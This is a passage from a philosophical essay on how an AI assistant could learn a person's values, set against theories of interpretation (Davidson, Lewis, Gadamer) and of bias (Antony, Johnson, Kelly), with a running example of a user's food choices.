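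Kemp and colleagues add that some abstract knowledge may appear innate only because children acquire it before the details. In one simulation, they gave their model two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. Its estimates of each bag's contents remained uncertain, but its estimate of how mixed a typical bag is became fairly certain.

These replies weaken Mikhail's argument but don't refute it. The size principle compares rules that a learner can already represent, so it doesn't explain how a child comes to have the concepts of a means and a side effect. May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning must also explain the rules against these. He thinks Nichols's account relies too heavily on what parents and society call violations. Many Americans changed their minds about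 same-sex relationships after someone they loved came out as gay, without any authority telling them the rule had changed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow for this kind of change, because their learner can adjust its principles to fit its attachment to a particular person.

May suggests that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would be evidence against Nichols's view. Today's chatbots don't provide this test, since they learn from far more words than any child hears. On either view, a child starts with some way of representing and comparing rules. The two sides disagree about how specific that starting point is.

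### Learning how people make mistakes

In the experiments on rules, someone tells the learner which acts are violations, but nobody tells Ana's assistant which of her desserts are mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner from behaviour in many tasks.

One study used simulated agents moving through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby rewards, and others misjudged risks. The learner assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes. This assumption alone wasn't enough, because it didn't rule out explanations that reverse both the planner and the rewards. The researchers therefore tried two further assumptions. One was that the agent is close to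 optimal, so they first trained the learner's network to imitate an optimal planner. The other was that the learner knows the true rewards in some tasks, so they gave it 7,000 mazes with known rewards before it had to infer the rewards in 1,000 more.

They then measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards that each learner had inferred.

| What the learner assumed about the agent | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all agents |
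|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Close to optimal, with the details learned | 86.4% |
| True rewards known in 7,000 mazes, planner learned | 89.5% |
| Same planner in every maze, with no optimal starting point | 2.6% |

The last learner found almost nothing of value, yet it predicted behaviour well. In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the learner that began near optimality. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes this problem.

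The learned planners also did worse than an exact planning method when the agents were optimal, earning about 86% and 87% of the maximum compared with 98.1%. All the agents were simulated, and real people's mistakes may be harder to learn.

A related approach, meta-inverse reinforcement learning, uses earlier tasks to learn a prior over goals, or what people are likely to be trying to do. The method wasn't designed to find systematic mistakes, so Shah and colleagues, who cite a 2018 paper on it by Xu and others, suggested learning a prior over planners in a similar way. More recent methods, such as Schwarzer and colleagues' system and *Model Spec Midtraining*, also depend on information about values from sources other than the behaviour.

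### Which assumptions remain at the top?

Adding another level to the model still leaves an assumption to be set at the top. In the marble model, the learner's expectations about α depend on another number, λ, which the researchers set to 1 in advance. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the topmost prior must always come from somewhere, and hope to make it "simple enough to be unobjectionable". They came close with the marbles, because changing λ had little effect on the general pattern of predictions. Every bag with two or more marbles provides evidence about α, so the starting assumption soon matters less.

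Some assumptions about values never become less important in this way. Suppose an assistant has records of ten million people who say they want to avoid cake but eat it on Fridays. It can learn how common this is and which people are most likely to do it. But if we reversed both the values and the planners of all these people, every record would stay the same, so the assistant can't learn from the records alone that people usually try to get what they value.

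Independent knowledge of some values would help. If we know that people don't want to burn their hands, then seeing them pull away from a hot stove shows that they aren't choosing the worst option. But to apply this to cake, the assistant must assume that people plan the same way in both situations, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Former cake-eaters who say years later that they are glad they stopped would be a closer comparison, but the assistant would have to trust what they say.

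A general assumption at the top can still do less harm than a specific one. Suppose that half of all users like spicy food, whatever their names. One assistant has a fixed assumption that 80% of people with Mexican names like it. What Ana eats may correct the estimate for her, but the assistant will start at 80% again for the next user with a Mexican name, even after a million others. A second assistant assumes only that people with similar names may or may not have similar tastes, and learns how similar those tastes are. Given fair samples of what people choose, it will learn that names don't predict taste and stop using them for new users. If the stereotype were true, the second assistant would need more data than the first and might serve its early users worse.

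Generality helps here because the second assistant can use experience to correct its beliefs about names, but it doesn't help when a learner interprets all its experience through the assumption. "People choose the best option most of the time" is a very general assumption, yet an assistant that never questions it will take each of Ana's Friday cakes as further evidence that she wants cake on Fridays.

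## Must an interpreter share some of the values being interpreted?

A visitor who didn't know Ana's language would have a harder task than her assistant, which at least understands her words. If she says "gavu" whenever someone brings cake, the word might mean "cake", but only if she has seen the cake and wants to name it. If she wants it gone, "gavu" might mean "take it away". To work out what she means, the visitor needs to know what she believes and wants, but can't ask her without already understanding her words.

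W. V. Quine concluded from a case like this that no translation is uniquely correct, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. His student Donald Davidson called the visitor's task radical interpretation and argued that the visitor can succeed only by assuming that Ana is mostly right about the world and mostly reasonable in what she wants. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

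### What charity assumes

Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* separates two parts of Davidson's principle, coherence and correspondence. Coherence concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. Someone who thinks Harry is a bachelor must also think he is an unmarried man, and someone who proposes to him must want to marry him or want something else that a proposal might achieve. Correspondence concerns how attitudes fit the world. If Ana accepts a certain sentence when it rains and rejects it when it doesn't, the visitor should take the sentence to mean that it is raining. In simple matters like this, he will find that she shares his beliefs. Davidson held that the same goes for desires. If cold rain makes the visitor want shelter, he should start by supposing that it makes Ana want shelter too.

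Coherence alone gets the visitor surprisingly far. In a later version of the method, Davidson starts from facts about which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, and uses a decision theory by Richard Jeffrey to extract beliefs from them. Let *d*(*S*) be how welcome it would be to learn that *S* is true, with 0 for news that makes no difference. A coherent person's attitudes satisfy

P(*S*) × *d*(*S*) + P(not *S*) × *d*(not *S*) = 0

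Suppose Ana would be equally pleased to learn that tomorrow's lunch is safe to eat and that it is free, so both have a *d* of 1. Learning that the lunch is unsafe would have a *d* of −999, so she must be 99.9% sure that it is safe. Learning that it isn't free would have a *d* of about −0.001, so she must think the chance that it is free is only one in a thousand. The visitor can calculate both probabilities before he knows what either sentence means, as long as he can recognise each one's negation.

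But the equation still holds if we multiply every *d* by −1, so coherence can't exclude a reading that reverses all of Ana's values. The visitor also has to assume that she tends to pursue what she values and that she shares some of his values.

### Lewis's six constraints

David Lewis, who applied charity to grue, gave a fuller list of such assumptions. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he would move in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind. He isn't asking how we could find out what Karl thinks in practice. His question is what makes it true that Karl has certain beliefs and desires and that his words have certain meanings. He proposes six constraints:

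- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given the life he has led.
- **Rationalisation:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he and the people he talks to normally try to speak the truth, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity:** a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** what he believes normally shows in what he is disposed to say.
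- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis takes these principles from common sense and thinks they define what beliefs and desires are. If he is right, some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for are part of the meaning of "want" rather than extra guesses about the facts. A planner that makes someone always take what they value least would then describe a person whose real desires we had labelled backwards, not an unusually unlucky person.

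Lewis's constraints help with the five readings of Ana's desserts. She eats fruit every Monday and cake every Friday, and says she wants to avoid cake.

| Reading | Her mistakes | Would people find the mistakes familiar? | Is her remark about cake true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values nothing | none | there are none | no |
| She values fruit on Monday and cake on Friday | none | there are none | only of Mondays |
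| She values cake on Monday and fruit on Friday | both days | no | only of Fridays |
| She values fruit on both days | Friday | yes, people often give in to sweets | yes |
| She values cake on both days | Monday | hardly, since nothing makes her eat the fruit | no |

Rationalisation excludes the first and third readings, because a person who values nothing has no reason for anything she does, and a person who is wrong on both days has reasons only for doing the opposite. It can't separate the last two, because in each she makes one mistake in choosing two desserts. Charity favours the one in which she gives in to cake, because we might have made that mistake ourselves. Truthfulness also counts against the last reading.

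That leaves two serious candidates. In the first, Ana makes no mistakes, but what she says about cake is wrong on Fridays. In the second, she tells the truth and makes one familiar mistake. Rationalisation favours the first and truthfulness the second, and Lewis gives no rule for weighing them. He accepts that several interpretations may be equally good compromises when none fits every constraint, and gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. Ana's desire for cake may be another, in which case there is no further fact about her for the assistant to find.

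Lewis refuses to accept a different kind of indeterminacy, in which two interpretations satisfy every constraint perfectly but differ about Karl's desires. He says a proof that this can happen would only show that we had overlooked a constraint. He calls this a credo, and it doesn't help anyone find the missing constraint.

Lewis said more in his later work about what the constraints demand. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, points out that Lewis never thought people were ideally rational, only close enough to it that we can make sense of them. Lewis divided his principles into two groups. Principles of fit connect beliefs and desires with evidence and behaviour. These leave more than one interpretation possible, so principles of humanity favour attitudes that we can find reasonable. For instance, they count against attributing to someone a basic craving for a saucer of mud.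 Lewis also thought that common sense has little definite to say about rare and puzzling cases. This modesty makes his theory easier to believe, but an assistant that has to order Ana's dessert on Friday may need a definite answer in such a case.

### Does charity make everyone like the interpreter?

An interpreter using a crude form of charity would ascribe their own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other constraints allowed it. For example, a visitor who enjoys beef would assume that Ana does too, and might look for some obstacle that made her refuse the stew. Lewis recognizes that the standard of what Karl ought to want is only our opinion, and answers, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

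Lewis does offer a better standard, though, in which Karl and the interpreter share a way of learning from evidence and a set of basic values, but differ in what has happened to them. The interpreter asks what those shared values would lead to in someone with Karl's evidence. A visitor who eats beef can understand Ana this way if he also dislikes causing pain and learns what she has read about farms. Lewis adds that the match need only be approximate, because upbringing can change even basic values, as when people learn to like raw eel.

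In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admits that he stated the problem too individualistically by considering Karl apart from others of his kind. Other people's lives are good evidence about Ana, but the interpreter has to decide which kind she belongs to. She is a human being, a woman, a vegetarian and perhaps a Mexican, and the interpreter would make a different guess about the lamb curry from each of these groups.

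Davidson expected that people who knew the relevant facts and fully understood each other would agree on their basic values. Lillehammer argues that Davidson's reasoning supports this only for a small core of values, such as consistency and taking the means to one's ends. Someone who ignored those entirely would have no recognisable goals. But two people can understand each other perfectly while one prefers ice cream and the other pickled eels. Communists, liberals and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but they still disagree about it. Davidson himself placed fairness and justice at some distance from the core.

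Davidson also argued that people who really disagree about whether an act is fair must share criteria for fairness, or they would be talking about different things. He concluded that one of them must be wrong about whether the act meets those criteria, so full information should end the dispute. Lillehammer finds several gaps in this argument. Applying a shared criterion may require a value judgement, as when people agree that a compliment is right if it does someone good but disagree about what is good for that person. Old criteria may extend to a new case in more than one reasonable way. People can also attach partly different criteria to a word and still be discussing the same subject.

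If these objections are right, the visitor can use charity to infer that Ana avoids pain and has reasons for what she does, but not whether she puts her family before her diet. A reward model built on Llama would lead to different advice for her on that choice than one built on Gemma.

An interpreter can also know about a value without sharing it. A con artist has to know what his victims hope for, but he doesn't have to hope for it himself. Davidson's visitor relies on his own values because he has no other guide to those of the woman he is interpreting, whereas a machine that has learned from human writing can use what it learned. Davidson's argument therefore shows that an interpreter must understand roughly what people value, but not that it must care about the same things, unless some values are impossible to understand correctly without caring about them.

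### Can an outsider see the pattern?

John McDowell defended something close to that last possibility in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). It may be hospitable to press a third helping on a guest, to leave a tired guest alone, or to warn one about the stairs. If we describe these acts without evaluative words, as movements and sounds, they may have nothing in common that sets them apart from inhospitable acts. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of evaluative concepts. On McDowell's view, we see why the acts belong together only by appreciating the concern behind the concept. An outsider needn't fully share this concern but must at least try to see its point. Someone who didn't could memorise a list of hospitable acts without knowing which new acts to add.

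Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn evaluative words from finitely many examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with each other. Two acts can't differ in value unless they differ in some other respect, such as what someone did or what came of it. So if no pattern in those other respects united the hospitable acts, the examples would be like a list of coin tosses, and nobody could use them to judge the next case. Since people do learn the word "hospitable", there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

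The argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, in which all learners fail on average because the labels follow no pattern. It gives good reason to think some pattern exists, but the pattern may involve people's reactions. Pleasant smells, for example, might vary widely in their chemistry and have little in common except their effect on human noses. A chemist with no sense of smell could still learn to predict which chemicals smell pleasant by studying people. McDowell could accept a pattern of this kind, because nobody could find it by studying only the chemicals.

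A learner may also miss a pattern that exists. People may continue a list of hospitable acts in the same way only because they share inductive biases, and a machine with different biases could learn from the same list and call something "hospitable" that they find appalling.

If McDowell is right, an assistant that describes meals only by meat, spice and temperature will never learn what Ana finds hospitable, however many meals it observes. It would have to learn about the concerns of hosts and guests. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, it could learn the concept without any human feelings, given enough examples, rich enough descriptions of them and suitable biases. Today's chatbots apply words like "hospitable" to new cases much as people do, which supports the second view. But they learned from writers who already had the concept, not from an outsider's description, so McDowell's defenders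 can say that the chatbots copied the pattern from people who could see it.

### Gadamer's case for prejudgements

Hans-Georg Gadamer's *Truth and Method* (1960), the best-known modern work of hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation), explains how an interpreter who starts with the wrong concepts can get better ones.

Gadamer started from his teacher Martin Heidegger's idea that all understanding has a "fore-structure" with three parts: we already have some familiarity with the situation, we approach it from some point of view, and we have concepts ready for describing it. Ana's assistant has counterparts of all three. It treats what happens at noon as lunch, looks at lunch as evidence of what Ana likes, and has the concepts of meat, spice and temperature.

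Gadamer called such starting points *Vorurteile*, the ordinary German word for prejudices, literally "pre-judgements". Warnke (1997), in *Legitimate Prejudices*, gives the example of seeing people's behaviour as voting or as commuting to work. An observer from a society without elections would see people putting paper into a box. Our prejudgement may be wrong about a particular foreign ceremony, but without any prejudgement we couldn't understand it as anything. Gadamer thought the Enlightenment was wrong to treat every prejudgement as an error, whether it came from haste or from tradition, and that doing so was itself a prejudice.

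Prejudgements come from a shared history of language, education and custom, so they are not just personal opinions. We also can't check them against independent evidence as we would a hypothesis, because we need some prejudgement to see what the evidence is.

On Gadamer's account, interpreters can revise their first impressions because each new part of a text can change how they understand the earlier ones. He draws on the hermeneutic circle, in which we understand the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts. Suppose Ana's food diary begins, "No cake this year!" We might expect the diary of a strict dieter. If a later entry reads, "Cake at Mum's, wonderful," we could take the first entry as a joke, or the later one as an exception for family. The next entries will fit one of these readings better than the other.

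To revise a reading in this way, we have to expect the text to make sense as a whole, because otherwise a contradiction would give us no reason to reconsider. Gadamer adds that we should expect the text to be true, just as we normally believe a news correspondent who was at the scene. Suppose Ana writes that eating eggs is worse for animals than eating beef. A reader who assumes she is wrong will look for a cause, such as a dislike of eggs, while a reader who considers that she may be right will look for her reason, and might learn something about farming as well as about Ana. We can drop either expectation if the text turns out not to meet it, but Gadamer thinks we have to begin with both.

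### Sorting the good from the bad

An incoherent interpretation can reveal a bad prejudgement, but a coherent one doesn't show that the prejudgement behind it is good. Warnke describes a man who assumes that women pretend not to want sex when they do. When a woman says no and struggles, he takes this as part of the pretence, so everything she does fits his reading even though it is wrong. His assumption works like the planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want. Warnke adds that conspiracy theories and paranoid delusions can be just as coherent.

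Gadamer offered two further ways to sort prejudgements. The first was distance in time. Contemporaries find it hard to judge a new work of art because they have interests and expectations that they don't notice. As these fade, it becomes easier to see which assumptions helped people understand the work and which got in the way. In the first edition of *Truth and Method*, Gadamer wrote that only temporal distance could separate true prejudgements from false ones. In the 1986 edition he changed "only" to "often", and explained in a note that the distance need not be temporal.

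The change was an improvement. Over time, people can forget a good interpretation or come to respect a bad one, and Ana needs her assistant to understand her within her lifetime. A friend from another country might notice within a week that the assistant treats every shared meal as a matter of individual taste. Distance in time or culture can help someone notice an assumption, but it doesn't show whether the assumption is wrong.

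Gadamer's second way is to expose a prejudgement to someone who can contradict it, and to take seriously that this person may be right. "Every experience worthy of the name thwarts an expectation," he wrote, and he thought an experienced person was ready for surprises rather than able to predict everything. The man in Warnke's example would have to consider that the woman may mean what she says.

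Warnke uses these remarks to define legitimate prejudices as those that continue to help us understand even though we have been open to the possibility that they would fail. Gadamer's example is the ideal of the classical. People can recognise that a classical education once meant an education for white European men, and still rely on its ideal of excellence when they decide what a more inclusive education should offer. By this definition, a prejudice's legitimacy is always provisional and depends on how well the prejudice has been tested.

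Warnke sees two difficulties in Gadamer's advice to examine our prejudgements and drop the arbitrary ones. First, the man's view of women isn't arbitrary if he inherited it from generations of other men. Second, a prejudgement influences us without our noticing it. As Jürgen Habermas objected, once we examine it, it becomes a position that we have to defend with arguments. Because we rely on other prejudgements while we examine one, we can test any of them but never all of them at once.

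### Can a tradition hide its own distortion?

Habermas's main objection, which he first made in the 1960s, was that openness may not be enough. Besides shared meanings, traditions include power and economic dependence, which also shape what people say and how others understand them. In one family, for example, the women might eat last and say that they prefer it. Their words would fit their behaviour, and everyone in the village would agree that they prefer it. An interpreter from the village who listened respectfully would conclude that the women value eating last, but they might say so only because they would lose their home if they disagreed.

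Habermas wanted social theory to explain, from outside such conversations, what distorts them. Gadamer replied that the theorist has prejudgements too, so the explanation is one more interpretation. Habermas also compared the critic of society to a psychoanalyst, who can explain a patient's words in ways the patient can't yet see. Gadamer answered that patients ask for treatment, while nobody has given the social critic that authority over other citizens. His objection also applies to an assistant that treats everything Ana says as a symptom.

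Gadamer is right that no critic stands outside every tradition, but some critics are in a better position than others. Someone could ask the women in private, or see what they do once they have their own income. These checks rely on assumptions, but they don't assume that what people say at the family table is sincere. They also show that Gadamer's second test is incomplete, because a partner can correct an interpreter only if she is free to contradict him and he is able to hear her.

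Warnke examines the dispute through feminist arguments about pornography. On her reading, Catharine MacKinnon claims that pornography affects how men understand women in general, so a man who sincerely wants to learn from women may take a refusal as a new lesson about desire. Other feminists reply that the campaign against pornography itself rests on a sexist stereotype, in which good women care only for romance. Each side attributes the other's disagreement to distortion, so neither can learn from it. Warnke recommends that each side start by assuming that the other may have something to teach it.

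This is good advice for two groups of feminists with considered views. Warnke doesn't extend it to racist and sexist beliefs about people's abilities, which she counts as prejudices that have plainly failed. It would be poor advice for the man whose partner says no, if it led him to treat his reading as a reasonable alternative to hers. She is the one who suffers if he is wrong, and he can stop without first settling what she means.

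### Hermeneutics and AI alignment

Developers often try to align an AI system by giving it principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) uses Gadamer to argue that someone must still interpret these principles in each case. Razeghi relies on work by Buyl and colleagues, who sorted the comparisons in alignment data into three categories: consensus, where all the relevant principles favour the same answer; conflict, where they favour different answers; and indifference, where no principle settles the choice. Conflict and indifference made up a large part of the data, and annotators disagreed with each other even in some cases of consensus.

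Suppose an annotator compares two replies to Ana's question about her mother's birthday cake. One better fits the principle "respect the user's goals" and the other better fits "support family relationships". The dataset records the annotator's choice as a single label, without the principle that decided it or the reason for putting that principle first. A company can then describe its chatbot as following both principles even if its annotators nearly always put one first. Razeghi recommends recording the reasons for such choices, as judges do in their opinions, so that others can review them.

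Razeghi also argues that tests on ready-made answers can miss how a chatbot interprets its principles in use, and gives a limit for the difference:

|average loss in use − average loss in the test| ≤ 2 × *L* × TV

*L* is the largest possible loss from a bad answer. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between how often each answer occurs in use and in the test. Suppose a test contains "share the cake" and "stick to your diet" equally often. In use, the chatbot gives each of these answers 30% of the time, and asks Ana what the party means to her the other 40%. TV is then ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.4. If losses range from 0 to 1, the formula allows a difference of up to 0.8, but a standard result for nonnegative losses lowers this to 0.4. The test doesn't measure whether asking Ana that question was a good response.

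This limit is sound and useful, but it doesn't depend on hermeneutics, since it would apply equally to a chatbot that recommended spare parts. Gadamer contributes the claim that a list of principles can't remove the need for judgement, and the cases of conflict and indifference support that claim well.

A Bayesian prior resembles a prejudgement in that both come before the evidence, are necessary, and can change. But Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses the learner already has, so an assistant that considers only meat, spice and temperature can't discover that Ana eats meat when refusing it would hurt her host. Gadamer's interpreter, by contrast, can gain a new concept from a conversation. In this respect a prejudgement is closer to a learner's whole setup, including its hypothesis space and behavioural model, than to its prior.

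Bayes' rule also takes the evidence as given. For Gadamer, a prejudgement helps determine what the evidence is, for example whether a plate of stew is a meal, a gift or a test of loyalty. A programmer could let the assistant consider all three possibilities, but would first have to think of them or build a system that can.

A person's prejudgements come from their life and tradition, and we can ask the person about them. A trained network instead combines its programmers' choices with the judgements of the many people who produced its data, and its guess about Ana may be one that none of them made. Even if the programmers disclosed all their assumptions, that would explain only part of the guess.

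Finally, Gadamer's reader may change his mind about the subject itself. If Ana's diary convinces him, he may give up eggs. A value learner that concludes "Ana thinks that eating eggs is wrong" has learned something about Ana, but it doesn't assess whether she is right. Most users probably wouldn't want an app that adopted the opinions of everyone it served. Ana can still contradict the value learner's account of her, as long as she is told what it is.

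## What makes an assumption a harmful prejudice?

Ana's assistant can't learn what she wants without assumptions that go beyond her record. If someone complains that its guess about Mexicans and spicy food is biased, the developers can reply that its no-meat rule is biased too. The philosopher Louise Antony calls this difficulty the bias paradox. *The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony, 2022) traces it to feminist philosophers who argued that nobody can be impartial, because everyone knows the world from a particular position. The same philosophers criticised male scholars for distorting the facts about women. But if impartiality is a bad ideal, it is hard to say what was wrong with those scholars' partiality. *The bias paradox* argues that anyone who gives up on pure neutrality must likewise either bring it back or accept that no bias is better than another.

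The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* describes several ways to avoid that choice. Researchers can use values to help choose their questions and evidence to answer them. A community can make people with different biases answer each other's criticisms, which may remove bad biases even if no member is free of them. Some philosophers argue that feminist values are true, so relying on them doesn't lead researchers away from the facts. The first approach is of limited use to Ana's assistant, because the question it has to answer with evidence is itself about someone's values.

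### The right tendency in the wrong place

Antony argues that bad human biases are useful tendencies at work in the wrong environment. She compares human biases to a bent coin. Stage magicians use such coins to delight audiences, but it would be wrong to bet with one against people who think it is fair.

Antony's main example is essentialism, the tendency to assume that members of a category share a hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. Even very young children do this, and it often works well, since a child who meets one wasp learns something about all wasps. Language can trigger it. In an experiment she describes, some children heard that "Rosie is a carrot-eater" and others that she "eats carrots whenever she can". The first group was much more likely to expect others they met in the same context to eat carrots.

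Essentialism does damage when people apply it to groups they see as alien. Only a tiny fraction of ticks carry Lyme disease, but most people agree with the statement "ticks carry Lyme disease" because the disease is dangerous and distinctive of ticks. Being wary of all ticks makes sense on a walk in the woods. When people think about a religion or an ethnic group in the same way, the crimes of a few members can convince them that the rest are dangerous. Antony gives the example of white Americans' attitudes to Muslims after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ana's assistant could make a milder version of this mistake if its developers treated "Mexican" as a type of user with its own tastes.

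Antony's theory explains why we can't judge an assumption by its origin, since the same habit of mind produces both useful beliefs about ticks and harmful beliefs about people. But she concludes that the problem is the environment, not the biases, which gives designers too little responsibility. Developers can change what an assistant assumes much faster than anyone can reform a society. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, thinks we probably need to change both systems and society, because changes to a system are easier to make but often bring only short-term improvement.

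Antony is stricter about biases that come from having a stake in the answer. Evidence doesn't correct a wish for something to be true, so she says tobacco companies shouldn't fund research on smoking. Similarly, if curry restaurants pay the app a commission, its developers have a financial incentive to conclude that Ana likes curry, whatever she eats.

### Two theories of bias

Johnson defends a functional view, on which every bias resolves underdetermination, just as an inductive bias does. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above and uses this to tell bumps from hollows. The assumption works well under the sun, though it also makes us see bumps on a flat page if the shading is right. In the deep sea, where light often comes from below, the opposite assumption would work better.

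Social biases have the same function. Johnson imagines a woman named Mary who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. At the first, a man who has written books claiming that women are poor at logical thinking rejects her. At the second, a woman who sincerely believes in equality feels that Mary is less suitable, and at the third, an algorithm trained on the careers of past students turns her down. All three go from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, but only the man has a belief about women that he would state. The functional view therefore lets us look for prejudice in a neural network without first deciding whether it has beliefs. But the assumption about light and the assumption about Mary are both biases on this view, and Johnson accepts that we need a further theory to tell good biases from bad ones.

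The philosopher Thomas Kelly makes badness part of the definition. His book *Bias* (2022) argues that an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as believing what the evidence supports or treating people with respect. Someone who rejected Mary despite her excellent mathematics grades would break the first norm. Kelly's theory also explains why two sides so often accuse each other of bias, because people disagree about which norms are genuine and tend to check their own conduct against the norms they already accept.

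Kelly (*In Defense of Bias*, 2025) replies to Johnson that many typical biases don't involve underdetermination. People who dismiss strong evidence because it is unwelcome are biased even if that evidence settles the question. Johnson concedes that confirmation bias fits her view awkwardly, and suggests that it may have evolved from abilities for dealing with underdetermination. Berker (*Comments on Kelly*, 2025) doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense at all. If he is right, "inductive bias" is an unfortunate name, but learners still need the assumptions it refers to.

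Some systematic errors don't look like biases. A review of Kelly's *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker for a certain kind of collision that is really the defender's fault. If he does this equally to both teams, he is incompetent but not biased. Another example in the review is people who believed, on the evidence they had, that the sun goes round the earth. Kelly answers similar objections by saying that he wants to capture what is important in the idea of bias, even if his account departs from ordinary usage in places.

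Value learners can fail in both ways. An assistant that misread all its users in the same way would, like the referee, harm them without favouring anyone. An assistant that misjudged Ana because her partner had been ordering on her account would have reasoned well from misleading evidence. Its developers would still need to correct it, but if they called it prejudiced, they would look for the wrong fault.

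Waters and Honenberger define bias as a departure from a standard of symmetry. To find what is wrong with a bias, they ask whether it represents something inaccurately, treats people unfairly, or violates a valid ideal of reasoning or procedure. In one of their examples, a charity promises to rank requests for food by severity of need and then by distance, but it puts requests from some areas last however severe the need. This violates the charity's own procedure and may also be unfair. They think a bias is almost always acceptable unless it has at least one of these faults, and even then it may be the best option available. Preferences are asymmetries too, so an assistant without any asymmetry couldn't represent Ana's preference for soup over stew.

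### Why values are a harder case

To show that an assumption distorts Ana's values, we would have to compare the assistant's account of them with the values themselves, which are what the assistant is trying to learn. This is harder than checking a visual illusion, where someone who sees a bump in a shaded drawing can touch the paper and find that it is flat. If one company's assistant treats Ana's Friday cake as a lapse and another's treats it as a pleasure she has chosen, each company can accuse the other of misrepresenting her.

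We can detect some faults without knowing what Ana values. If an assistant estimates an 80% chance that she wants a curry and a 40% chance that she doesn't, it violates the rules of probability. If it draws different conclusions about two users with identical records but different names, its developers should have to explain why. But an assistant could pass both checks and still assume that everyone wants the opposite of what they choose. To criticise that assumption, we need a standard for what people value.

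Nelson Goodman described a way to justify rules without an independent standard. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, he thought we should change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. He admitted this is circular but thought the circle was "a virtuous one". Philosophers later called the method reflective equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) notes.

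We could apply it to the rule that people's statements about what they want outrank their behaviour. The rule gives a plausible result for a smoker who wants to quit, but a less plausible one for an example in Johnson's *The Psychology Of Bias*, a roommate who expresses disdain for the restaurant chain Chipotle but goes there for lunch nearly every day. Many of us would conclude that she likes the food. We might change the rule so that statements outrank behaviour only if the person later regrets the behaviour. We would then test the new rule on Ana by asking whether she regrets the cake on Saturday.

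The main objection is that an equilibrium, like the coherent readings Warnke describes, can rest on a prejudice. A gambler may accept the rule that black is due after a run of red, and every bet that follows from it. Including more people's judgements makes an objection more likely, but it doesn't help if everyone included shares the prejudice.

Another possibility is for the app to tell Ana that it treats the cake as a lapse and ask whether she agrees. This has the great advantage of giving the decision to the person whose values are at stake. But people can endorse goals that they have adopted under pressure. Antony observes that most women probably do value family over career, but that social conditions force women, but not men, to choose between the two. If Ana says her diet comes first because her partner mocks her weight, her endorsement may show only what she has settled for. Her answer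 might also change from day to day.

These are good reasons to ask Ana privately and more than once, but they only weakly support overruling her. Someone would have to decide which pressures make her answer unreliable, and the assistant could then dismiss almost anything she said. Even if Ana is wrong about what she values, she may still be entitled to decide what her app orders for her.

The third approach is to ask whether an assumption is open to correction. This resembles Gadamer's test of exposing a prejudgement to someone who can contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson with a version for science. She thinks the main dangers of letting values influence research are wishful thinking and dogmatism, so researchers' assumptions mustn't stop them from discovering that their values are mistaken. For example, women who test the claim that women can't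 do mathematics have to assume that they can do it themselves, but they avoid dogmatism if they let other people check their calculations.

Two assistants can start with the same prejudice but differ in whether they revise it. Suppose both give Ana an 80% chance of accepting a spicy dish because of her name. The first treats this as if it had already seen her accept 8 out of 10 spicy dishes, so after she refuses ten more, its estimate falls to 8/20, or 40%. The second explains each refusal as an attempt to fit in with her colleagues and stays at 80%. The second is clearly worse, although both make the same suggestions at first.

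But being open to correction doesn't make the first assistant fair. Ana has to refuse seven spicy dishes before its estimate falls below 50%. If it had started another user at 5 out of 10, that person would have to refuse only one. Some assumptions that a learner needs also fail the test, such as the assumption that people usually try to get what they value. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, no record of behaviour can refute that assumption. We can still criticise it by argument, as Anderson's appeal to public criticism allows.

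### Can an accurate generalisation wrong someone?

The guess about Ana's name might be false, but suppose it is true on average. Say 70% of users with Mexican names like spicy food, compared with 40% of other users, and the two groups are the same size. An assistant that suggests a spicy dish to everyone is right 55% of the time. If it suggests spicy dishes to people with Mexican names and mild dishes to everyone else, it is right 65% of the time.

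Some people would say there is nothing left to criticise. The psychologist Joseph Cesario argues that research on bias shows only that people use information they have learned is probabilistically accurate. Ignoring such information can also hurt people. Waters and Honenberger point out that we want a hospital to treat patients with different risk factors differently, since treating them all the same would waste resources on people who don't need them.

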